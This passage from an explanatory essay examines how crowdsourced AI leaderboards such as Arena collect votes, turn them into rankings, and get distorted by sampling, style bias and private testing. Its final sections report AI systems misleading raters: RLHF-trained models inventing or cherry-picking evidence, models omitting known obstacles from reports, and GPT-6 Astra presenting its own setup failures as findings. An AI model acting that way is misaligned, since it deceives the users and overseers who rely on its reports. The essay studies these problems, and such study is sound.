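An organisation that knows its own mix of questions can correct for the difference between that mix and the sample's. It divides the votes by question type, works out each system's share of wins within each type, and averages those shares, weighting each type by how common it is in the organisation's own mix. Jung and colleagues built a tool that does this with Arena's votes. A company making a tutoring app, for example, could drop the programming prompts and give more weight to school subjects.

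Reweighting reduces the effective size of the sample. If the medical service in the example reweights 10,000 votes from the voting site, the result is about as precise as 4,900 votes with the right mix from the start. That loss is often acceptable. A more serious problem is that reweighting corrects only for recorded differences. A hobbyist testing a chatbot with a medical puzzle and a patient worried about a new symptom both write "medical" prompts, but they may judge the answers differently. If only the topic is recorded, giving the hobbyist's vote more weight does not correct for that difference.

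Another remedy is to recruit the raters, as Prolific, a company that finds research participants, did for its HUMAINE leaderboard. It paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to pairs of anonymous models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Participants chose their own topics and wrote at least three messages, each sent to both models. The researchers recruited separate groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then weighted the results to match census figures.

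Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. But the groups were similar in size, so chance alone would not easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics.

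HUMAINE covers only two countries, and its census weights adjust for the raters' demographics but not for what they ask. People paid to chat for 15 minutes on any topic may not ask what they would normally ask an AI system.

SEAL Showdown takes nearly the opposite approach. Scale AI gives its contributors free access to a range of models and occasionally interrupts a conversation to ask for a comparison (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). The prompts therefore come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Users can decline the comparison before they see the answers, so the votes still come from people willing to vote.

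Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, calls the resulting rankings "representative", but the users are not typical of the public. Nearly 89% have a college degree, over half have an advanced or professional one, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. Scale AI's leaderboard, published since then, lists about 7,400 to 23,800 votes per model. If those votes are independent, Hoeffding's bound limits the sampling error in each model's win rate against the opponents it met to at most 1.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

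Although the two panels used different methods, Google's Gemini models did better with older users in both, which makes it more likely that the age difference is real.

The result does not always depend on where the prompts come from. GPT-5 ranked surprisingly low on SEAL Showdown, so Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts to test it against 12 other models. Over 846 comparisons, it again lost to all but one of them. However, the annotators worked for Scale AI, which also ran the platform, and Scale AI notes that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 partly for work as an agent, which a chat window does not test.

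The samples differ widely. Programming and AI account for about 30% of Arena's prompts, and coding accounts for 12.4% of SEAL Showdown's. In HUMAINE, only 2.4% of conversations sought any kind of technical assistance. The categories don't match exactly, but the gaps are too wide for definitions alone to explain. Each sample might fairly represent how some people use AI, but none can represent how everyone does.

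An organisation that keeps records of its users' requests can avoid much of this difficulty. It can draw about 1,050 past requests at random, have two systems answer each one, and ask its own users to compare the answers without knowing which system wrote them. A sample of that size is enough to detect a margin of 0.05 nine times out of ten, but it will leave out requests people start making only after the new system arrives.

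## How votes become a ranking, and what distorts it

Two systems can be compared by counting which one wins more votes, but ranking hundreds of them is harder. According to Arena, its users had judged more than 400 public models by April 2025, which form about 80,000 pairs. Collecting the 1,050 votes needed to detect a margin of 0.05 for every pair would take 84 million votes. A platform therefore has to infer how most pairs compare from votes on other pairs, and this inference can go wrong in ways that more votes do not correct.

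### How Arena collects its votes

A visitor to Arena types a prompt on any subject and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation until one model seems better, and then presses one of four buttons: the first is better, the second is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation should not sway the voter. Chiang and colleagues report that the platform also filters out conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker, since the name could reveal who wrote an answer.

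Arena began in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It had collected 3 million votes by April 2025 and more than 82 million by the end of June 2026, when over 10 million people were using it each month. The later total includes votes on images, video and web search.

Arena became a company in April 2025. Since September of that year it has sold AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how its users judge models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that these sales reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models. Arena has a conflict of interest because it earns money from companies whose products it ranks, though no evidence has emerged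 that payment has changed a ranking. Outsiders can partly check the rankings because Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes.

### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that odds multiply. Suppose A beats B in two votes out of three, which is odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C in three votes out of four, or 3 to 1. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no voter has compared A with C.

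That assumption is enough to give every system a single score. Write O(i, j) for the odds that system i beats system j, and suppose that O(i, k) = O(i, j) · O(j, k) for any three systems. Pick one system r as a reference and let w_i = O(i, r) be the strength of system i. Then O(i, j) = w_i / w_j, and so

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

Leaderboards usually report the logarithm of the strength, s_i = 400 · log10(w_i), plus a constant. In terms of these scores,

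P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_i − s_j)/400)).

The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores. The number 400 comes from chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A score of 1,200 means nothing by itself, since adding 100 points to every score would not change the predictions.

Arena chooses the scores that would make the recorded votes most probable. It gives less weight to votes on pairs it showed often, so that its choice of pairs does not skew the result. It also calculates a range of plausible scores for each model. In the method Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose range lies entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

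The gaps on a leaderboard are easier to judge as win rates. The last column uses Lee's formula for a 90% chance of detecting a difference:

| Lead in points | Share of votes won | Direct votes needed to detect the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 51,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 515 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 134 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 16 |

A user would hardly notice a 5-point lead, since the better system wins only about 507 of every 1,000 votes between the two. Votes against other opponents also help establish the lead, but less efficiently. If the two systems never met and faced only shared opponents of similar strength, confirming the lead would take about four times as many votes.

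First place can therefore depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing two votes from a set of Arena data, or 0.003% of the total, moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another into first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a small and much weaker model, and under Bradley-Terry such a loss lowers a score more than a loss to an equal does. Two models that can swap places this easily are practically tied, which makes the result less alarming than it sounds.

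A ranking can also leave out whether voters thought either answer was good. Moondra and colleagues, in their analysis of Arena's data, count a tie as half a win for each model and drop votes for "both are bad". Such votes made up 17% of the log that Chen and colleagues studied.

### Similar models

The assumption that odds multiply is closely related to Luce's axiom, a principle from choice theory which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. In a well-known counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom implies that the commuter will take each of the three a third of the time. A real commuter would probably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

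Similarity matters in two-way contests too. Two near-copies differ in only a few details, so a voter can compare those details directly, and the slightly better copy may win more often than its general popularity would suggest. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Before examining the votes, they sorted the pairs into versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from the same company, and unrelated models. They then gave each kind of pair its own multiplier k:

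log-odds that i beats j = k · (s_i − s_j).

Bradley-Terry requires the multiplier k to be the same for every pair of models. With k set to 1 for unrelated models, the estimates were 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same model, and 1.12 for other pairs from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. This is a lead of about 105 points instead of 73. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 for the same three groups, which are also above 1 but less certain.

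This error hardly affects the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, models moved by 2.2 points on average and none moved more than three places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In their simulations, about 260 votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within roughly three percentage points. An estimate based on votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes were collected.

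Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot be used to test what happens when a third is added. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four AI judges, which made 138,400 choices among two or three answers. Adding a near-copy of one answer raised the odds that judges chose the other original answer over the copied one by about 10%, compared with adding an unrelated answer of similar strength. The bus example predicts this shift. Within single prompts, however, it was only about 3%, which could be chance. Part of the effect may therefore arise because related models do well on the same prompts.

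### Preferences that run in a circle

A more serious problem for a single score is that a group's preferences may have no consistent order, even when each person's do. Take three voters and three systems:

- Ann prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Cara prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara vote on three systems, A, B and C. Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A, so each contest is decided by two votes to one. Whichever system the three adopt, two of them would prefer the same alternative. Bradley-Terry gives all three systems the same score and so predicts an even split in every contest, which doesn't match any of the results.

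Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because three million voters divided equally among these three opinions would produce the same circle. A single voter can also produce a circle across three kinds of prompt, if they rank the systems differently for each kind.

However, circles do not seem to be a large problem on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues tried statistical models that allow for them, but these predicted unseen votes almost no better than plain Bradley-Terry.

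If a circle does occur, one response is to stop looking for a single winner. A maximal lottery, an idea from the theory of voting, gives each system a probability instead of a rank. Let M(i, j) be the share of votes that i wins against j minus the share that j wins. The lottery chooses probabilities p_i so that

Σ p_i · M(i, j) ≥ 0 for every system j.

A system drawn from the lottery wins at least half the votes on average against any rival. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cara, each system gets a probability of one third. If one system beats all the others, it gets a probability of one. Adding identical copies of a system only divides that system's probability among them. Under Bradley-Terry, by contrast, extra copies can change the order of the other systems.

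In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), Khalaf, Wang and colleagues applied this method to 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, with the votes grouped by prompt language. When the votes were pooled, the maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were concerned that this choice served some language groups badly. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would prefer opposite models 42 to 47% of the time.

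Those reversals are weak evidence by themselves. In the most disputed pair, English-language voters preferred Claude Opus 4, while the Chinese, Polish and Russian groups preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the English group cast only 54 votes, and the other three cast 5, 17 and 10. If two models were equally good in every language, the English group would still disagree with all three others by chance one time in eight, and the 23 models form 253 pairs in which this could happen.

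A second result is more convincing. Khalaf and colleagues designed a "robust" lottery that does as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. When they chose the probabilities using 80% of the votes and tested them on the rest, the worst-served group did better than under the ordinary lottery, so at least some of the differences between groups were real. Like the small set of models that Moondra and colleagues recommend, such a lottery does not name a single winner, but it may describe people's preferences more accurately.

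### Choosing how to count

Different methods of counting can produce different winners from the same opinions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate this with 23 voters who rank three options. Four voters rank them A, B, C and four A, C, B. Nine choose B, C, A, four choose C, A, B, and two choose C, B, A. Three established voting rules give three different results:

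| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places, transfer its votes, repeat | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Accept majorities from the largest down, skipping any that would complete a circle | B, C, A |

If voters compared every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry would give the same ranking as the Borda count, because both would order the options by total wins. That ranking would put C first, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C.

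No rule can avoid every such difficulty. In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for any method that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If the method accepts every possible set of individual rankings, follows any unanimous preference, and ranks A against B using only how each person ranks those two, then it must always follow the strict preferences of one particular person. The usual solution is to drop the last condition and let opinions about C affect how A ranks against B. Bradley-Terry does this too, since A's score depends partly on A's results against C.

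Conitzer and colleagues conclude that AI developers should use social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, to decide whose opinions to collect and how to combine them. They expect this to make the results fairer, more accurate on questions of fact and easier for people to accept. They focus on training models with human feedback, but an evaluator who turns votes into a ranking must also choose a rule. A platform can use the theory to understand what each rule sacrifices and choose one deliberately before seeing the results, although the theory does not establish which rule is right.

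*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory directly to leaderboards, with the goal that the top k models serve the whole population of users. It requires that no more than a limited share of users prefer any one model outside the top k to every model in it, and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The paper finds that Bradley-Terry rankings of Arena data can violate this condition, and it offers a method that satisfies it. The method needs roughly k or more comparisons from each user, but Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average.

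*Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* (sarin and Bao, 2024) criticises the habit of calling such voting democratic, and a fairer counting rule would not answer its objections. Voters on these platforms cannot discuss the question, form coalitions or object to the choices on offer. They can only supply judgments in a form that companies find useful. They are unpaid and have little say in how anyone uses the resulting models. The essay acknowledges a tension in its argument, since adding discussion would demand even more unpaid time.

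Arena offers its voters free access to models in return. But the criticism is still a strong reply to Angelopoulos's comparison between voting on Arena and taking part in a democracy, because Arena's voters choose between two answers and, unlike citizens in a democracy, don't choose who governs them. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that Arena measures preferences, since a consumer survey can show which product people like without giving them any power over the manufacturer.

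### Changes in voters and prompts

The growing harshness that Chen and colleagues found towards unchanged models also shows up in individual voters. Among the 24,508 voters they could follow for at least a month, using coded network addresses, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. A newcomer's first vote on the same two models was also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived.

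A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" across all votes hardly changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%. People's standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that their standards reflect longer experience.

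A platform can correct for this by measuring the monthly drift on some unchanged models and subtracting it from the verdicts on others. When Chen and colleagues did this, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction matters less for Bradley-Terry because it relies on side-by-side comparisons, which stayed consistent.

A change in what people ask is harder for Bradley-Terry to handle. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian prompts grew from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that leaves the platform keeps a score based on the older mix of prompts. The paper also reports that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

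They then simulated four models while the mix of tasks changed. Withdrawing one model halfway through produced a different final order from keeping all four. They chose the simulated win rates themselves, so the result shows that withdrawing a model can distort a ranking, but not how often this has happened.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

People can manipulate a ranking by voting dishonestly, a risk that *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) analyses. But Arena's best-known controversy concerned a service the platform itself provided, which let companies enter an unreleased model under a code name, see how it scored, and decide whether to release it.

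Singh and colleagues examined about two million votes and collected more samples from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks.

Testing many versions is an advantage because every score includes some luck. A company that enters several versions and publishes only the best score can expect a higher result than it would get from a single entry, even if the versions are identical. The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena, and they scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

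Companies also learn from the prompts their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also allowed a company to receive up to 20% of the votes on its unreleased model.

To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with an AI judge, the copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a model from Meta. The copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the score fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%.

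The version of a model that people vote on may differ from the one released to the public, which can mislead anyone who chooses a model by its score. This happened with Llama 4, when Meta entered a separate version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

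### Arena's reply and its present rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of these findings. The main disagreement was over how much a company gains from private tests. An early simulation by Singh and colleagues put the gain at 100 points or more. LMArena objected that it drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width instead of simulating votes. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A revised simulation by Singh and colleagues fits Bradley-Terry scores to simulated votes and gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions.

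These figures are compatible because they measure different things. After 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, luck typically moves a score by about six points, so the best of 50 identical models should come out roughly 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. The 50 points also include real differences between versions. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best model is a good thing, and that fresh votes soon remove the effect of luck. Both points are fair, but a company that enters several versions, unlike one that enters only one, can choose the version Arena's voters like best, perhaps for its style as much as its accuracy. Fresh votes from the same public will confirm that preference.

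LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points. But this does not answer the criticism, because a company that can discard its unlucky results benefits from that noise.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. However, it promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that companies may test several versions, so the earlier rules were evidently not explicit enough. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

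The dispute over open models' share of the data was partly about definitions. LMArena objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. The lower figure counts only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' estimate rises to 38.6% if it includes open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training methods may be secret. LMArena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often, to give users a better experience.

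LMArena pointed out that the 112% gain came from an AI judge, not human votes, so the experiment does not show how much the same training would help a model on Arena itself. It is still relevant because ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the present rules, which adopt only some of what Singh and colleagues recommended:

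| Recommendation | Arena's present rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Arena shares results privately, and the company may withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed number, subject to the system's capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions | No such requirement |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
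| List every retired model | A public list records them all |

Arena has dealt more firmly with the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A company that wants a score at launch for a model it has not yet fully released must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test that version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can no longer stop the test or keep Arena from publishing the score.

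The rules also address luck in private tests. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The rules do not say whether Arena then discards the old votes. If it keeps them, the effect of luck on the score shrinks more slowly. A score that was 11 points too high by luck after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 new ones, which would raise the model's predicted win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51%.

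## What raters miss, however many of them there are

The proposal also assumes that a rating is evidence of an answer's quality. Extra raters strengthen that evidence only if they judge better than chance and don't all make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is when its members are not very reliable themselves. Suppose that one of two answers is right, that each of n raters picks it with probability p, and that they err independently. If n is odd, the probability that the majority picks the right answer is

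P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where the sum runs over every k above n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 51% of the time | 53% | 58% | 98% |
| 45% of the time | 37% | 16% | almost 0% |

A big enough crowd turns even a slight individual advantage into near certainty. It does the same to a slight disadvantage.

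Voting platforms seldom collect 101 votes on the same two answers. They collect single votes on many different prompts, but something very like the theorem still applies. Suppose system A gives the better answer in a share 1/2 + d of cases, and raters recognise the better answer with probability p, whichever system wrote it. A's share of the votes is then

(1/2 + d) · p + (1/2 − d) · (1 − p) = 1/2 + (2p − 1) · d.

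If d is 0.10, perfect raters need 263 votes to detect A's lead, by Lee's formula. Raters who are right 60% of the time shrink the margin to 0.02, which takes about 6,600 votes to detect. A website can still collect that many. Raters who are right 45% of the time produce a margin of −0.01, and about 26,000 votes would then give a 90% chance of wrongly concluding that the worse system is better.

A rater who doesn't know the answer can still be right about half the time by tossing a coin. Raters do worse than that only when something misleads them, such as a wrong answer that sounds better than the right one, and whatever misleads one rater will probably mislead others.

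### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four questions out of five. The fifth question has a plausible wrong answer, and each rater gets it right only 20% of the time. Each rater is then right 60% of the time overall, as in the top row of the table. But a majority of 101 raters gets the first four questions right almost every time and the fifth wrong almost every time, so it is right about 80% of the time instead of 98%. Adding more raters would not raise this above 80%.

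An experiment on judging computer programs gives an idea of how much people's errors overlap. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had students with programming experience decide whether programs written by a language model were correct. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If correctness had been the only thing the verdicts had in common, the correlation between two students would have been about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24, so something else about the programs was swaying them in the same direction. Part of this influence may have been legitimate, for instance if they all leaned towards programs that were nearly right.

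Errors that raters share do not always invalidate a comparison between systems. If two systems make mistakes equally often, and those mistakes are equally likely to fool raters, the main effect is that the systems look closer in quality than they are. The worse system can be rated higher when its mistakes are more likely to fool raters than the other system's.

### Whether voters prefer accurate models

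In July 2026 Arena added a check on factual accuracy to its rankings, on the grounds that voters rarely have time to verify what they read. It drew past contests at random and split each answer into single claims. It kept only claims that a web search could settle, such as one about a default setting in a programming library, and excluded opinions, such as one about a president's performance. AI agents with web search then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena adjusted these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels.

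The audit covered over 2 million claims. About 1.3 million came from 130,000 contests in Text Arena, the main chat service, and 87% of those claims were true. The rest came from Search Arena, where models can look things up, and 89% of those were true.

Even at these accuracy rates, false claims were common. Text Arena answers averaged five claims, so 87% accuracy means about two false claims for every three answers. If errors were independent, half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one. Search Arena answers averaged nearly ten claims, of which about one was false.

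Arena found only a weak positive link between models' preference and accuracy scores. Most of the models that voters liked best did worse as accuracy counted for more. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gained or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models lost or held steady. Preference scores have risen for nearly every company's models, but the accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same over the past year.

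The audit shows that a high place in the voters' ranking is poor evidence of accuracy, but it does not prove that voters overlook errors. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims, and voters reasonably dislike refusals. That would weaken the correlation between ranking and accuracy even if every voter caught every error.

Arena now offers a ranking that combines the two, although readers have to switch it on. For an audited contest between answers A and B, it computes

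y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/τ)),

where t is the average probability that an answer's claims are true, and τ is a constant that makes these results vary as much as the votes do. A value of y near 1 counts as a clear win for A. An answer without checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true on the whole, and beats one whose claims are false. Arena then fits a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and the accuracy results together, giving accuracy a weight of 25% by default.

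Under the formula, an answer with a single true claim beats a thorough one with nine true claims out of ten, and a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong birthday. The votes are meant to correct the first problem, since people prefer useful answers, but they do little about the second if voters can't tell that the dose is wrong. The 25% is also a matter of judgment, and a hospital would presumably want a higher figure than someone choosing a system to write poems.

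### Whether style is a bias or a merit

If accuracy explains little of what people prefer, presentation may explain some of the rest. Compar:IA is a public voting platform run by the French government, where visitors compare two anonymous models much as they do on Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that had a winner, measuring each answer as it stood when the user voted.

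They used style control, an extension of Bradley-Terry that Arena had introduced earlier. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b_A − b_B + Σ g_f · D_f.

Here b is the strength of a model, D_f is the difference between the answers in some feature f, such as the amount of bold text, and g_f is how strongly that feature goes with winning. The votes determine all the b's and g's at once. Ranking models by b then predicts which model would win if the two answers had the same style.

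When the researchers looked at formatting alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. Controlling for length and language reduced this to 11%, because long answers tend to contain more bold text. Length added 8.3% to the odds, and a more varied vocabulary, measured in a way that barely depends on length, added 16.8%. Readability made little difference.

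These effects are modest on any one vote. In an even contest, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. They matter because a model that habitually uses heavy formatting benefits repeatedly. Including all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's own website in July 2026, switching on its version of style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

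People disagree about whether this improves the ranking. If bold text wins votes regardless of what it says, style control removes a bias. But better models may also organise their answers better, in which case style control understates their quality. Numbered steps, for example, make a recipe easier to follow. Arena defends rewarding style as part of communicating well, and considers the real danger to be that polish hides mistakes. Its factuality audit is meant to find those mistakes directly.

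Zilinskas and colleagues tried to settle the question by comparing the rankings with tests that don't involve voting. Adjusting for formatting brought the ranking no closer to any of seven such tests. On the broadest, an index from the research group Epoch AI, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The samples were small, with 38 models for that index and as few as ten for others, so the decline after adjusting for formatting could easily be chance. But the results don't support the idea that style control reveals the more capable models. GPT-5.3's rise to first place looks right to people who already believed it was the best, but their opinion isn't an independent test of the ranking.

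An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by showing people the same content with and without the formatting. Until someone does this at scale, it makes sense to publish both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend.

Two of their findings suggest that some of the effect is bias. The advantage of bold text was 15.8% in conversations with a single question but only 3.1% in longer ones, while the advantage of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. Readers can see bold text at a glance but have to read to notice vocabulary, so they may rely on bold less once they have read more. However, users choose whether to continue, so those in longer conversations may also differ in other ways. The association with bold was also strongest for questions on politics and law, at 64% and 44% when the researchers considered formatting alone. Arena's audit found models least accurate on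 legal and government tasks. The platforms differ, and the French figures for single topics are rough, but formatting may persuade readers most on the topics where they most need to check the facts.

### Training that makes mistakes more convincing

The mistakes described so far were accidental. But developers also train models to earn high ratings, which a model can do either by answering better or by making its wrong answers harder to spot. In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues tested which of these happens.

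Researchers had a small language model answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They then trained one version of the model against a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and another against a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of such arguments. Paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, without knowing whether it came from a model before or after this training.

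The training left the model about as accurate as before, but evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training with the Arena-based reward. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

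With the reward based on judgments of arguments, evaluators' accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%. By Condorcet's formula, if 101 of them erred independently and found every question equally hard, their majority would be right 93% of the time before the training and 4% afterwards. With the Arena-based reward, individual accuracy fell from 59.2% to 51.8%, and under the same assumptions the majority's accuracy would fall from 97% to 64%.

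The three-minute limit explains part of this, because the passages ran to about 5,000 tokens and few people can read more than a fifth of that in the time. But the evaluators earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one, while visitors to a voting site get no reward for checking.

A second experiment found a similar effect in programming, where the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. This is weaker evidence because the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated careless checking, since the researchers had seen that evaluators typically tried only two or three simple tests.

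The models in these experiments are old and tiny by current standards, but newer ones still produce work that looks better than it is. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test on real freelance projects in which GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model. The picture it supplied, made with an image generator, would have impressed anyone judging by it, but the 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

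OpenAI has reported a less obvious version of the same problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who reads only the report can't mark the model down for an obstacle it didn't mention. Neither example shows that training on human ratings caused the behaviour, because nobody compared these models before and after that training, as Wen and colleagues did with theirs.

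### Work that takes expertise or hours to check

People now give AI systems jobs that would take a professional days, and a rater can't judge the results at a glance. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models work through thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or returned unusable results, which anyone might notice. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. A rater would have to read those sources too to catch such an omission. Irving and Askell expected errors to become harder to notice as systems improved, and this seems to be happening.

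Epoch AI graded this kind of work by hand. It gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) reports that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye, who wrote the paper, would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a colleague had submitted it.

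Some of the faults were obvious even to a non-expert, such as a very cluttered chart that Fable 5.1 produced, but others were easy to miss. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and a casual reader would take them for one.

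In a second round in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. People who knew the work graded it carefully and found a large difference that automatic tests had missed.

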